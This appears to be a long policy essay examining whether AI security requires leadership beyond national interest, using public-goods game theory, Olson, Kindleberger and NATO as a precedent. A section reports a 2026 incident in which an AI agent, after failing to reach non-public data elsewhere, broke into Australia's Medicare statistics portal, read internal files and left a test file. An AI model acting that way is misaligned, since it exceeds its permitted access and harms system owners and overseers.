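# Leadership above national incentives in AI security, and NATO as a precedent

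## The argument and its terms

Some people in AI governance argue that states and companies will do too little about the cross-border dangers of advanced AI while each weighs only its own gains and losses. They see the solution as leadership that rises above national interest. They cite the North Atlantic Treaty Organization (NATO), the military alliance that the United States, Canada and ten European countries founded in 1949, as proof that states can produce such leadership and build a lasting institution on it.

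The Michael Dukakis Institute's *From Ankara to Boston* (2026), an unsigned essay prompted by the NATO summit in Ankara in July 2026, is a recent call for this kind of leadership. It presents the United States as the natural "steward" of frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time. Two American companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, build the strongest of these models, according to the institute, and Washington decides which allies may use them. The newest can reportedly find and exploit security holes that most human experts would miss. In June 2026 American export controls paused allied access to Anthropic's most cyber-capable models while safeguards were under review, and OpenAI's newest model went at first only to approved American firms. Access then widened to some 150 organisations in more than fifteen countries. The institute sees this sequence as prudence followed by partnership.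 It tells Europeans who want to depend less on Washington that "a technology this dangerous must have a gatekeeper", and that the safest gatekeeper is a state whose constitution has restrained power for 250 years.

The same events could also be explained by self-interest. A government that cared only for its own country would also have held back the strongest models, served its own firms first and let allies in once it understood the risk. The American constitution limits what Washington may do to Americans, but it does not entitle a Polish power company to a model that would help it find vulnerabilities in its own systems. The essay therefore argues for a leader without showing that this leader would act beyond its own interest. The institute also does not argue from NATO's founding, and uses the summit only as a setting.

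### Five premises and a conclusion

The full argument, including the NATO precedent, requires five premises. They concern AI security problems, meaning dangers that advanced AI poses to the safety of states or their people through theft, misuse, attack or loss of control.

1. When each state or company follows its local incentives, some AI security problems get less protection than all the parties together would want.
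2. Bargaining among equals does not cure this shortfall, and a leader can.
3. NATO shows that such leadership has existed and that states can build it into an institution.
4. AI security resembles the problem that NATO solved, in the respects that mattered to the solution.
5. Someone is able and willing to lead now.

The conclusion is that states should build an institution for AI security around leadership that looks past national interest.

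A critic can reject some of these premises and still accept the others. Someone who thinks NATO is a poor model for AI can still accept that AI security needs a leader, and loses only the evidence that states can supply one. A critic can also admire NATO but doubt that any government today would do what the United States did in 1949, and that doubt has grown. In *Allies and partners*, a brief for the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, Scott and Pan (2026) call for cross-border coalitions and shared public institutions on AI while observing that decades-old alliances are fraying. Fraying alliances make a leader more useful, which strengthens the case for leadership, but also harder to find, which weakens the premise that one is available.

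### Local incentives, public goods and free-riding

Local incentives are the gains and losses to a single state or company, excluding the effects on others. For example, a factory owner acting on local incentives considers the money he saves by not buying filters, but not the harm his smoke does to his neighbours' health.

A public good is a benefit that nobody can be excluded from and that one party's use does not reduce for others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Goods* gives the example of a streetlight. If Bob pays for one, he cannot stop his neighbour Sally from walking home under it, and her use of it leaves him with just as much light. National defence is the standard large-scale example. Free-riding means enjoying a shared benefit while leaving others to pay for it, as Sally does.

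The encyclopedia illustrates the difficulty with a numerical example about a radio station, and the same numbers work for the light. Suppose the light costs 150 and is worth 100 to each of the two neighbours. Together they value it at 200, so both would gain by splitting the bill. The table shows what each neighbour ends up with after the bill is paid.

| | Sally pays | Sally does not pay |
|---|---|---|
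| Bob pays | Bob 25, Sally 25 | Bob −50, Sally 100 |
| Bob does not pay | Bob 100, Sally −50 | Bob 0, Sally 0 |

Bob does better by keeping his money whether he expects Sally to pay (100 against 25) or not (0 against −50). Sally reasons the same way, so the street stays dark, although both would have preferred to share the cost. Game theorists call this the Prisoner's Dilemma.

Real cases fit the table only loosely. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* names three conditions that together tend to produce free riding: what each member gets depends mainly on what the others contribute, each member gives up more by contributing than its own contribution returns to it, and one member's choice has little effect on what the others do. The size of the group also matters. David Hume observed in the eighteenth century that two neighbours can agree to drain a meadow they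 share, because each knows that the project will fail if he doesn't do his part, while a thousand neighbours cannot, because each looks for an excuse to leave the work to the rest. This complicates any quick move from AI security to the need for a leader, because if only two companies build the strongest models, as the Dukakis Institute claims, the parties that matter most may be closer to Hume's two neighbours than to his thousand.

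Contributing can mean giving something, as when people volunteer for military service, or holding back, as when they limit pollution. AI security requires both. Defences against cyberattack cost money, and a company that delays a dangerous model loses sales to rivals that don't delay theirs.

Access to a frontier model is not a public good, because the supplier can refuse it to a whole country, as happened under the export controls of June 2026. Economists call it a club good, meaning that others can share it without using it up but its owner can exclude them, as with a seat in a half-empty cinema. Safety from stolen models is a public good, because if an American company guards its models well, every country is safer from the thieves, whether or not it helped to pay for the guards. The stewardship essay is largely about rationing a club good, whereas the shortfall in the first premise arises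 most clearly with public goods, so skill at controlling access is weak evidence of willingness to pay for a benefit from which no one can be excluded.

### Three senses of leadership

In this argument, leadership is action by one party that gets others to cooperate. It comes in three forms, each of which could occur in the dark street example.

A provider pays more than its share. Suppose Sally keeps a shop on the corner, so the light is worth 200 to her instead of 100. She will pay the whole 150 herself and still come out 50 ahead, and Bob gets the light for free.

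A neighbour with no money to spare acts as broker, drawing up a contract under which Bob and Sally each owe 75, but only if both sign. Neither can be left paying alone or free-ride on the other, so each chooses between 25 with the contract and 0 without it.

An authority gives binding orders. If the town council fines anyone who refuses to pay, and sets the fine above 75, paying is the better choice for both Bob and Sally, whatever the other does. Thomas Hobbes proposed this solution for civil peace in *Leviathan* (1651), where a sovereign is strong enough to make cooperation the safer course for everybody. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that somebody must pay for the inspectors and the penalties, which creates another opportunity to free-ride.

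The leading state, which scholars of international relations call a hegemon, is the one with the largest share of the relevant power. It is the obvious candidate for provider, but a broker can be quite small, and an authority need not be a state.

None of this proves that a leader is necessary. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), the political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied communities that kept their shared natural resources from ruin without state regulation or division into private property, under conditions that others could reproduce. Her cases are evidence against the claim that equals can never manage a shared problem by themselves. The second premise depends on whether states and AI companies meet similar conditions, which her cases don't establish.

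### NATO, and the words for what it is

Foreign ministers of twelve countries signed the North Atlantic Treaty in Washington on 4 April 1949 to create a common defence against the Soviet Union. NATO now lists thirty-two members, of which Finland (2023) and Sweden (2024) are the latest to join. USAFacts' *What is NATO and why was it formed?* describes the alliance's main purpose today as defence cooperation among its members, who also use it as a forum to consult on political and security questions. Members decide by consensus, discussing a question without voting until they reach a decision that all can accept. This applies at every level, from the North Atlantic Council, the chief political body, down to the committees, and NATO dates the practice to its creation. The treaty does not mention the rule, as the Swedish defence research agency FOI (2024) notes. It developed through practice,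 and it survived a proposal by some American senators to abolish it in 2003, after the allies had quarrelled over the war in Iraq.

NATO decides by consensus, so even its smallest member can withhold agreement. Because NATO does not give its members orders, it is poor evidence for leadership by authority. Its Secretary General acts as a broker, whose main tasks include steering members towards consensus. We would need to examine the historical record to determine whether the United States has been NATO's provider, and what it gave up to do so.

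NATO is an alliance, a standing agreement among states to defend one another, usually against an outside adversary. A coalition forms for one common purpose, may include rivals, and may end once that purpose is met. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that wants states to halt the advance of AI until they can develop superintelligence safely, bases much of its case on this difference. MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) takes as its models the wartime partnership of the Western powers with the Soviet Union and the truce in which Chinese Nationalists and Communists suspended their civil war to fight Japan. MIRI says an alliance such as NATO exists to deter a threat, while a coalition exists to defeat one. It thinks deterrence would fail because too many powerful actors want superintelligence, and it looks to the United States and China, the two chief rivals,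 to lead the effort together.

Other writers use these terms less strictly. *Policy on the AI Exponential*, by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposes a "coalition" of democracies that would share chips, deny them to adversaries and defend one another with AI. This coalition would be an alliance, because its members would have a standing pact of mutual defence against outsiders. Amodei would also like the whole world to join eventually, and it would then stop being an alliance because there would be no outsiders left.

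That alternative would be close to collective security, in which all states, including rivals, agree to act against any one of them that breaks the peace. The United Nations Charter rests on this idea, as the League of Nations did before it. NATO instead practises collective defence, which protects members against outsiders. The League's history shows how hard it is to restrain a member. When Japan seized Manchuria from China in 1931, both countries belonged to the League. It deliberated for about a year, then condemned the invasion without committing anyone to act, and Japan left the League.

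AI security problems can be external or internal. A foreign state that steals a model is the kind of outside adversary that members formed NATO to counter. A company inside the leading state that loses control of its own model is an internal danger, which a pact against outsiders does not address. MIRI concedes that its own comparison has a related weakness, because the threat it wants to defeat is not external in the way a hostile state is.

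### What "above national interest" can mean

The phrase has at least three meanings, and the argument is sound only if it uses the same one from the second premise to the conclusion. Evidence that NATO's leader took a generous view of its own advantage is not enough to conclude that AI needs a leader that gives up its advantage or rules over other states.

The most demanding meaning is sacrifice, in which the leader accepts a net loss for the good of others. If AI security requires this, NATO is a precedent only if the United States expected a net loss and went ahead anyway. The premise that someone is willing to lead now would then hold only if some government would tell its voters today that it expects a net loss and will go ahead. Even the Dukakis Institute does not ask for this, since its steward keeps the technology and controls access to it.

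On a milder reading, the leader acts from long-term self-interest, accepting a burden now because it expects to benefit later from a safer or richer world. The shopkeeper who buys the streetlight leads in this sense, and she sacrifices nothing. MIRI appeals to Washington and Beijing on similar grounds, asking them to cooperate so that neither perishes. This reading makes the premises about NATO and about a willing leader much easier to defend, but it also changes the diagnosis. If a state's own long-run gain makes up for the burden of acting, its local incentives, properly counted, already favour action, and the obstacle is short-sightedness more than free-riding. Persuasion and better information might then achieve some of what the argument relies on a leader to do. Such leadership lasts only while the leader believes in the gain, and a new government could judge that gain differently.

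"Above" can also describe a body with authority over states, whose orders bind them whether or not they agree. NATO is not an example, because it decides by consensus. Amodei rules the idea out for his coalition, in which each nation would keep full authority over its own affairs. Anyone who wants such an authority for AI must look to other precedents, and also faces a problem in Hobbes's scheme. Everyone may prefer some sovereign to none and still fight over which one, because different sovereigns suit different subjects. The Dukakis Institute regards it as settled that power over frontier AI will end up in few hands, and asks only whose. The Europeans who call for strategic autonomy dispute its answer, and they can do so without denying that AI is dangerous or that somebody ought to lead.

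## AI security problems that national incentives leave unsolved

The first premise is that some AI security problems get too little protection when each state or company follows its local incentives. The example of the dark street suggests a simple reason, that whoever pays for a light also benefits neighbours who don't. But one neighbour can buy a streetlight by herself, while householders along a flooding river must each build up their own stretch of bank, and the water comes in at the lowest stretch. How far self-interest falls short, and whose behaviour has to change, depends on how separate efforts combine.

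### Three ways in which efforts combine

In 1983, the economist Jack Hirshleifer compared three ways that individual efforts can combine to produce a shared good. Hal Varian illustrates them in *System Reliability and Free Riding* with the walls of a besieged city. If the strength of a single wall depends on all the work that goes into it, every builder's effort adds to the city's safety. If the wall varies in height and the attackers climb over at the lowest point, everyone's safety depends on the builder who did least, which is called a weakest-link problem. If the city has several walls and only the highest matters, one good builder is enough to protect everyone.

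Scott Barrett's *Why cooperate?* (2007) applied the same division to public goods that countries share. Jonathan Anomaly (2009), in *Book Review*, gives examples from the book. Eradicating polio is a weakest-link problem, because it succeeds only if every country takes part. Protecting the ozone layer depends on the sum of many countries' efforts. Diverting an asteroid with a missile system takes a single best effort, because one country could build the system and protect everyone.

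A simple version of Varian's model shows how the temptation to free-ride differs between these cases. Suppose that *n* parties share a computer system. Each gains 1 if the system stays secure and loses 1 for every unit of effort it makes. Let P be the chance that the system stays secure, and P′ the amount that one more unit of effort adds to that chance. P′ shrinks as effort grows, because the parties take the easy precautions first.

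When efforts add up, a party that counts only its own gain stops at P′ = 1, because further effort is not worth it to that party. Further effort would also help the other parties, so a group of *n* parties would do best to continue until P′ = 1/*n*. With ten parties, that means continuing until an extra unit of effort adds only a tenth as much as it did at the point where each party stops by itself. The shortfall therefore grows with the size of the group.

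Under a weakest link, one party's extra effort is useless unless the others match it. Raising the lowest level by one unit takes *n* units of effort from the group and returns *n* × P′, so the group wants to stop at P′ = 1. Each party wants to stop there too, provided it expects the others to keep up. Any number of identical parties can therefore reach the right level by themselves. Glenn Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, found the same pattern in experiments where players contributed in turn, with the least free-riding under a weakest link and the most when only the best effort counted.

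This would help AI security only if the parties trust one another to be careful and are alike in their abilities and stakes. Trust matters because a careful party's effort is wasted if the others are careless. Likeness matters because a party that finds security harder than the rest, or has less to lose, stops early, and the others then have no reason to go beyond its level. Varian shows that when members differ in how hard they find it to take care, a group becomes less secure as it grows, since a larger group is more likely to include a member who finds it very hard. The member that does least may simply find more safety not worth the effort, rather than be free-riding, since it gets no more safety than the others.

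### Sorting the AI problems

Hirshleifer's scheme predates frontier models, and several AI security problems combine two of its types.

| AI security problem | How efforts combine | Where local incentives fall short |
|---|---|---|
| Theft of model weights, the files that make up a trained model | Weakest link among those who hold a copy | The holder with the poorest guards bears only part of the harm |
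| AI-aided cyberattack | Single best effort in finding and repairing a flaw in shared software; each operator must then install the repair | The finder pays for a repair that everyone can use |
| AI-aided biological weapons | Weakest link among capable models, and among countries | Each country gets only a fraction of the benefit of prevention |
| Incident reporting | Sum of efforts for general lessons; a warning about one incident depends on whoever knows of it | The party that reports bears the embarrassment, and others get the warning |
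| Pre-release testing | Single best effort in devising tests; weakest link in applying them | A developer that delays a release for tests loses sales |
| Pace of frontier development | Mutual restraint among the few developers at the front | A developer that holds back alone may fall behind |

Biological weapons are the clearest weakest-link problem in the table. Barrett (in the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues*, 2006) puts defence against bioterrorism in this class because a pathogen released in one country endangers all the others. A government that prevents an attack gets only a fraction of the worldwide benefit, and it cannot count on other governments to be as careful. Barrett therefore expects governments to spend too little on prevention and more on limiting the damage, for example by stockpiling vaccines.

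If one company trains its AI model to refuse questions about pathogens, a terrorist can turn to another capable model that answers them. Three researchers at Los Alamos, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, doubt that safeguards on models can prevent this. Their paper, *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* (Generous, Cook and Pruet, 2025), calls the safeguards notoriously brittle. It adds that freely downloadable models are not far behind proprietary ones, and that the United States cannot control what other countries release.

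Once somebody has devised a good pre-release test, every developer can run it, but the test protects nobody from a model whose developer skips it. Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI, Anthropic chiefs warn UN against unilateral AI control* reports that Amodei called for common global standards for testing models at the UN Security Council in September 2026. His own company, Anthropic, has said that it may lower its required safeguards if another developer passes a dangerous level of capability without them, as *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) notes. Varian's model predicts that a careful party will adjust to a careless one in this way, because safeguards that nobody else matches cost money and add little to everyone's safety.

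### Five sites and one stolen model

An example with invented numbers shows where effort to prevent theft matters. Five sites hold copies of the same model. The chance of theft in a given year is 2% at each of four sites and 30% at the fifth. The model stays safe only if no copy is stolen. If the risks are independent, the chance of that is 0.98⁴ × 0.70, or about 65%, so the chance of at least one theft is about 35%.

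| Change | Joint yearly risk of theft |
|---|---|
| None | about 35% |
| The four good sites halve their risk to 1% | about 33% |
| The weak site reduces its risk to 2% | about 10% |

Heavy spending at four sites achieves almost nothing, while ordinary security at the fifth removes most of the danger. The spending at the four sites would make no difference at all in a pure weakest-link problem, where a thief can tell which site is weakest and goes straight there.

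Whether security at the weak site improves depends on who bears the loss from a theft. Suppose a theft does harm worth 100, of which 10 falls on the site's owner. Better security there lowers the joint risk by about 26 percentage points, which is worth 26 to all parties together but only 2.6 to the owner. If the work costs 10, the owner will refuse, although the world would be better off by 16. The other parties, who bear the remaining harm of 90, would gain about 23. They could pay the full cost and still gain about 13, which would be a better use of their money than adding more security at their own sites.

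Such payments have worked before. Since 1990, the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, has compensated poorer countries for the extra cost of giving up the harmful chemicals. It has also threatened countries that stayed outside with trade restrictions. The campaign against smallpox is less encouraging. Barrett reports in his chapter for the International Task Force on Global Public Goods that eradication saved the world about $1.35 billion a year for some $98 million in international aid, a return of about 459 to 1. Some poor countries could not eliminate the disease without help, but governments gave little beyond what the World Health Organization's assembly had obliged them to pay, and the campaign nearly failed. Since states were reluctant to pay even when the return was so high, nobody should assume that they will volunteer to pay for guards at a foreign data centre.

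Legal liability is another remedy. Varian finds that a rule of full compensation does not work well when security depends on the weakest link, because parties that are sure of recovering their losses have no reason to guard their own sites. A better rule sets a standard of due care and makes a party pay only if it fell below that standard. Each party then also knows how much care to expect from the others. A court can apply such a rule within one country, but it may have no power over the owner of a weak site abroad.

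### Two models of the race

The pace of frontier development is a problem of mutual restraint, which Barrett covers in a separate chapter of his book. Each developer, or the state behind it, can race ahead or hold back until its models are safe. Many people describe the race as a prisoner's dilemma, like the one between Bob and Sally. Others see it as a stag hunt, in which hunters can bring down a stag only if all of them stay at their posts, but any one of them can leave to catch a hare.

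The payoffs below are illustrative. In the prisoner's dilemma, racing against a rival who holds back brings the largest prize.

| Prisoner's dilemma | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | A 5, B 5 | A 0, B 8 |
| A races | A 8, B 0 | A 2, B 2 |

As on the dark street, each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, so both race and get 2 when they could have had 5 by holding back. A promise to hold back doesn't help, because each side gains by breaking it. Trust doesn't help either, because the more certain A is that B will hold back, the more A stands to win by racing. Only a change in the payoffs would solve the problem, such as an enforced fine of more than 3 for racing.

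For the stag hunt, only the reward for racing alone has to change, from 8 to 3.

| Stag hunt | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | A 5, B 5 | A 0, B 3 |
| A races | A 3, B 0 | A 2, B 2 |

Now A prefers to hold back if B does (5 against 3) and to race if B races (2 against 0). The game has two stable outcomes, one in which both hold back and one in which both race, because neither player gains by changing course alone. Which outcome they reach depends on what each expects the other to do. With these numbers, A should expect to do better by holding back if it thinks B is more than 50% likely to do the same. A needs assurance, such as inspections that would reveal whether B was racing, but punishment isn't necessary. Assurance becomes harder to provide as the reward for racing alone rises. If that reward were 4.5 instead of 3, A would need to be more than 80% confident that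 B would hold back.

### Which model fits

The choice between the two models depends mainly on what a lone winner would get. People who favour racing say that the winner takes everything and the loser cannot recover. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, presents this argument and then disputes it. If they are right, the lone winner's reward should be closer to 8. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), an article on international law, also classes AI development as a prisoner's dilemma, which it describes as a basic barrier to cooperation where no third party enforces agreements.

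Katzke and Futerman take the opposite view in *The Manhattan Trap* (2025). They think a race to superintelligence is so dangerous, even for the winner, that a state should prefer joint restraint to victory. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) assigns 5 to mutual restraint, 3 to racing alone and 0 to holding back alone, as in the stag hunt table, and ranks mutual racing between the last two. These numbers express the view that the race is dangerous for everyone but are not evidence for it. Roussel and colleagues are more guarded in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), where they find conditions under which a moratorium on superintelligence would serve a state's own interest. In *The Selfish Moratorium*, a summary from the Chair Ethics and AI at KU Leuven, they leave open whether those conditions hold at present.

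A third possibility, more awkward for the first premise, is that governments which consider the danger small may see no shortfall between themselves, and so have no interest in inspectors or penalties. The game in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) shows how this could happen. Players choose between safe and unsafe development over many rounds. In any one round, two unsafe players earn 2 each and two safe players earn 1 each, so both would rather be unsafe together. Game theorists call this Deadlock. It becomes a dilemma only because unsafe choices build up a risk of disaster. Over the whole race, two players who are always safe can expect 59 each, while two who are always unsafe can expect 68 each multiplied by their chance of avoiding disaster. Being unsafe together is therefore better for both players as long as the risk stays below about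 13%. That threshold depends on values chosen for the experiment, so it is not an estimate for real AI. Countries outside the race could still see a shortfall, because they share the risk and win no prize.

Governments' conduct so far does not show whether the AI race is a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), a paper for the London think tank Chatham House, describes the United States and China as competitors who put national advantage before cooperation. Each regards superintelligence as a great prize and defeat as a threat to its existence. They would race in a prisoner's dilemma, but also in a stag hunt if they distrusted each other. A better test is whether a government that could verify its rival's restraint would stop too, as it would in a stag hunt. Nobody has been able to run that test, and according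 to the paper, China cannot accept inspections that open its model weights and training to outsiders. Even a stag hunt, though easier to solve than a prisoner's dilemma, would therefore be hard to solve.

Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who co-chairs the United Nations' independent panel on AI, rejects the idea that companies are trapped. He told the Security Council in September 2026 that "the race is not a law of nature; it is the product of choices", and that the companies make those choices. This is a good argument against treating the race as inevitable, but it does not show that a company could stop alone without loss. Players in a prisoner's dilemma also have a choice, and their individual incentives still lead them to a result that is worse for all of them. Bengio also claimed that the race threatens every nation. This better supports the stag hunt model, where each player does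 best by cooperating if the others do, because a threat to every nation makes winning less valuable. He urged governments to set up binding international rules, Yeni Şafak reports.

Uncertainty about where the danger begins could undo cooperation even among states that fear it. Barrett (2013) modelled climate treaties with a threshold beyond which catastrophe follows. A treaty can easily coordinate countries that know where the threshold lies and have much to gain by avoiding it. Uncertainty about how bad the catastrophe would be makes no difference, but coordination normally collapses when the location of the threshold is uncertain. Frontier AI resembles this last case, because developers have not agreed on the level of capability at which a model becomes too dangerous to build. Mengesha draws the same parallel from experiments with climate games. Research that located the threshold could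 therefore produce some of the cooperation that the argument relies on a leader to produce.

### The Medicare breach

An incident in 2026 tested incentives in practice. On 18 June (19 June in Australia), an OpenAI agent, an AI system that carries out a task by itself, was researching medical spending. After trying and failing to reach non-public data at one Australian health agency, it broke into the statistics portal of Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, drawing on documents the government gave to parliament, reports that the agent retrieved both public and non-public data. The agent read parts of the portal's internal files and left a small test file on the server. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records.

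OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, while reviewing billions of past runs after the company's agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July. OpenAI told Services Australia, the agency in charge of the portal, on 10 September, by email to an inbox for tips from the public. Staff read the email the next day, confirmed the security hole on 15 September and took the portal offline that evening. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese's office heard on 19 September. Albanese then told OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that the company had taken "way too long", according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australian Medicare Portal, Says Report*.

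Eighty-four days passed between the breach and the email. For up to 55 of those days, OpenAI seems not to have known what its agent had done, and it then knew for at least 29 days without telling the agency. OpenAI said it wanted to finish its investigation and then give a detailed account, according to the blog Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026). The company now says it should have shared its first findings sooner.

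The rest is inference. While OpenAI investigated, anyone else who found the hole could have used it, so an early warning would have been very useful to Australia, but it would have brought OpenAI awkward questions and bad publicity. Local incentives would produce a delay of this kind. They might also explain the first 55 days, since much of the harm from a company's failure to watch its agents falls on others. But a cautious security team checking its facts would have produced the same 29-day delay, and the published record does not show what OpenAI's managers weighed. The company also reported a breach that the agency had not noticed. If OpenAI had wanted only to avoid embarrassment, silence would have served it better, at least until someone else discovered the breach.

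The Australian side also had reasons to keep the breach quiet. The agency's head of information security wrote that he would seek OpenAI's agreement to publish nothing about it unless both sides consented. Other governments with similar portals could have used the news, but he was not responsible for their safety, just as OpenAI was not responsible for Australia's. Moving the duty to report from companies to states would therefore not remove the problem. When SARS, a deadly respiratory disease, broke out in China in the early 2000s, the government kept the outbreak secret, and the disease spread around the world within weeks. China had no legal duty to report it, because the international health rules of the time required countries to report only plague, cholera and yellow fever.

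States have since revised those rules, and Mengesha cites their fixed deadlines for raising the alarm as a model for AI. A deadline helps because it removes the choice between reporting early and waiting to report more fully. Mengesha also proposes a public register where developers and governments would state in advance what they will do in a given emergency. Some would post bonds that they forfeit if they fail to act.

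### What one state can do alone

A national government could begin any of these remedies. Australia could require any company whose system enters an Australian network to report it within days, and according to Information Age, the breach has strengthened the Australian government's case for an AI safety law in 2027. The United States could go further because OpenAI is within its jurisdiction. It could require American developers to warn victims wherever they live, set minimum security for every American site that holds a frontier model, and require tests before any American release. If all five sites in the theft example were in one country, that country's government could fix the weak one by law. Wilkinson and colleagues argue that Washington has no incentive to accept international limits on its AI industry, partly because it can regulate at home whenever it likes.

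One state acting for itself can also supply a good that needs only a single best effort. According to Barrett's chapter for the International Task Force on Global Public Goods, the country that gains most will probably supply such a good if its own benefit exceeds the whole cost. Americans developed the polio vaccines for American patients, and the whole world uses them. Suppose that a set of tests for dangerous AI models costs 100 and is worth 150 to the United States and 50 to all other countries combined. The United States has enough reason to pay for the tests itself. If they cost 180, no country would buy them alone, although together the countries would gain 20, so someone would have to arrange a shared purchase.

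Anomaly warns that even goods one country could provide alone tend to be undersupplied, because each capable government hopes that another will pay. Governments also neglect measures that would clearly benefit their own citizens, either because they defer to an industry or because they aren't paying attention. A state that leaves its own developers' models poorly guarded is failing to serve its national interest, and leadership that looks beyond national interest would not fix that. The case for such leadership has to rest on dangers that one state's laws cannot address, such as a poorly guarded copy of a model in another country or a rival government that will not slow down unless others do.

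## What leadership adds, and whether it must rise above self-interest

If a poorly guarded copy of a model sits in another country, somebody has to get that country to act. The second premise is that a leader can do this and bargaining among equals will not. The standard arguments come from two economists, Mancur Olson in the 1960s and Charles Kindleberger in the 1970s. Olson's leader acts purely for its own gain. The motives of Kindleberger's leader are harder to classify, because he thought that leading was a burden but also that every country lost when none led.

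### Why a large stake matters

Olson (1965), in *The Logic of Collective Action*, argued that people in a large group who all want something won't necessarily work together to get it. He imagines an industry of many small producers who would all earn more if the government imposed a tariff. One producer's dues make no visible difference to the lobbying campaign, so a producer who thinks only of his own income free-rides, even if he is certain that the tariff would benefit him. Loyalty may not be enough to overcome this. Olson points out that governments can appeal to patriotism and that they provide law and order, yet every major state in modern history has taxed its citizens rather than live on voluntary contributions.

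The problem gets worse as the group grows. Each member's share of the benefit shrinks, a few members are less likely to gain enough to act for everyone, and organising the members becomes harder.

A member with a big enough stake is the exception. Let V be what the good is worth to the whole group, C its cost, and F the fraction of V that goes to one member. That member gains F × V, so it will buy the good alone if

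F > C / V.

The streetlight cost 150. When Bob and Sally each valued it at 100, each received half of the total benefit, but the cost was three-quarters of that total, so neither would pay alone. Once Sally had a shop, she valued the streetlight at 200. She then received two-thirds of the total benefit of 300, and the cost was only half of that total, so she would pay alone.

Olson calls a group "privileged" if it has a member who, like Sally the shopkeeper, would pay for the good alone, and "latent" if it is so large that nobody notices whether any one member contributes. In an "intermediate" group, nobody would pay alone, but members do notice who contributes. Olson saw no general way to predict whether such a group would get the good. A latent group gets it only through coercion or "selective incentives", which are rewards and penalties that depend on whether a member contributes.

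The countries threatened by an engineered pandemic are close to a latent group, while the few companies at the frontier of AI form an intermediate one. Frontier models are a club good, and access to them could serve as a selective incentive for others to contribute to a public good. The United States could, for example, refuse its newest models to a country that leaves its data centres unguarded.

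### A shared defence that costs 60

In an invented example, ten states could build a shared defence, such as a centre that finds and repairs flaws in software they all use, at a cost of 60 a year. Nine are small and would gain 5 each. The outcome depends on how much the tenth, the leading state, would gain.

| | Leading state gains 70 | Leading state gains 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Leading state pays | 60 | 48 |
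| Small states pay | Nothing | Three partners pay 4 each |
| Leading state ends up with | 10 | 2 |
| Each paying partner ends up with | No partners | 1 |
| Each other small state ends up with | 5 | 5 |

With a gain of 70, the leading state receives 61% of the total benefit, while the cost is 52% of that total, so it pays alone. It might threaten to build nothing unless the others contribute. They need not believe the threat, because the leading state would lose 10 by carrying it out and each of them would lose only 5. Olson called this outcome the "exploitation" of the great by the small, and suggested that it might explain why large countries bear so much of the burden in the United Nations and NATO.

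With a gain of 50, the leading state would lose 10 by paying alone. If three small states pay 4 each, all four payers come out ahead, but the six outsiders do best because they get the defence for nothing. Every small state would therefore rather be an outsider and may wait for others to volunteer. Two partners would not be enough, because the leading state needs more than 10 from them and neither will pay more than 5. Asking all nine to pay looks fairer, but each state can hold out for a bribe if nothing happens until everyone signs. Olson raises this objection to schemes that need unanimous pledges.

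A broker could help here. In an appendix written for the 1971 edition, Olson describes a leader whom the parties trust or fear, who can guess which of them is bluffing, or who saves them time. Such a leader can sometimes arrange a better deal than the parties would reach alone, and may keep part of the gain. The four payers in the example have 5 to share, so they would still gain from hiring a broker who charged less than that. The broker could be one of the small states.

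Without the leading state, the other nine would gain 45 from a defence that costs 60, so no bargain among them could make it worth buying. The leading state is therefore necessary, yet it finishes ahead in both versions. Sacrifice would matter only if the bargain failed. The leading state could then build the defence alone, losing 10 so that the others could gain 45. A competent broker could get the same defence built without anyone taking a loss.

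Self-interest also limits how much protection a leader buys. Suppose the leading state that gains 70 could improve the defence for another 10, and the improvement is worth 14 in total to the ten states, divided as before. The leading state's share is about 8.5, less than the cost, so it refuses. Olson's solution is to split the cost of each improvement in proportion to the benefit. The leading state would then pay about 6 to gain 8.5, and the other nine would together pay about 4 to gain 5.5. A self-interested provider will probably supply some protection but less than the group wants, and a better agreement on sharing costs can make up the difference.

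### The missing stabiliser of the 1930s

The economist Charles Kindleberger blamed the length and depth of the Great Depression on a lack of leadership. In *The World in Depression* (1973), he argued that the world economy needs some country to steady it, and that in 1929 no country did. Eichengreen and DeLong, in *New preface to Charles Kindleberger, The World in Depression 1929-1939*, quote the three tasks he gave this country. It had to keep its market open to goods that exporters could not sell elsewhere, make long-term loans abroad when business was bad and private lenders tended to pull back, and provide cash in a panic to banks that had run short.

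Britain had done this work before 1914 but could no longer afford it, and the United States had the money but was unwilling. In 1931 a banking crisis began in Vienna, a minor financial centre, and spread to Berlin and then to London and New York. Each country tried to protect itself, and in Kindleberger's words "the world public interest went down the drain", along with everyone's private interests.

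If everyone's private interests suffered, America's did too, so a far-sighted American government would have led out of self-interest. Kindleberger did not count on such foresight. Eichengreen and DeLong note that he expected America's willingness to bear the burden of leadership to weaken in later generations.

Political scientists developed his claim into hegemonic stability theory. According to *Hegemonic stability theory*, an article that assesses the evidence, all countries are tempted to free-ride in a world of only small and medium-sized ones, and only a hegemon has both the power and the motive to provide economic stability by itself. A world with a hegemon is an example of what Olson called a privileged group.

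One depression is weak evidence for a general theory, and its causes are disputed. The economists Milton Friedman and Anna Schwartz emphasized monetary policy in the United States, an explanation Kindleberger thought too narrow. If they were right, much of the damage came from a government that failed its own people, and better domestic policy would have helped even without a world leader.

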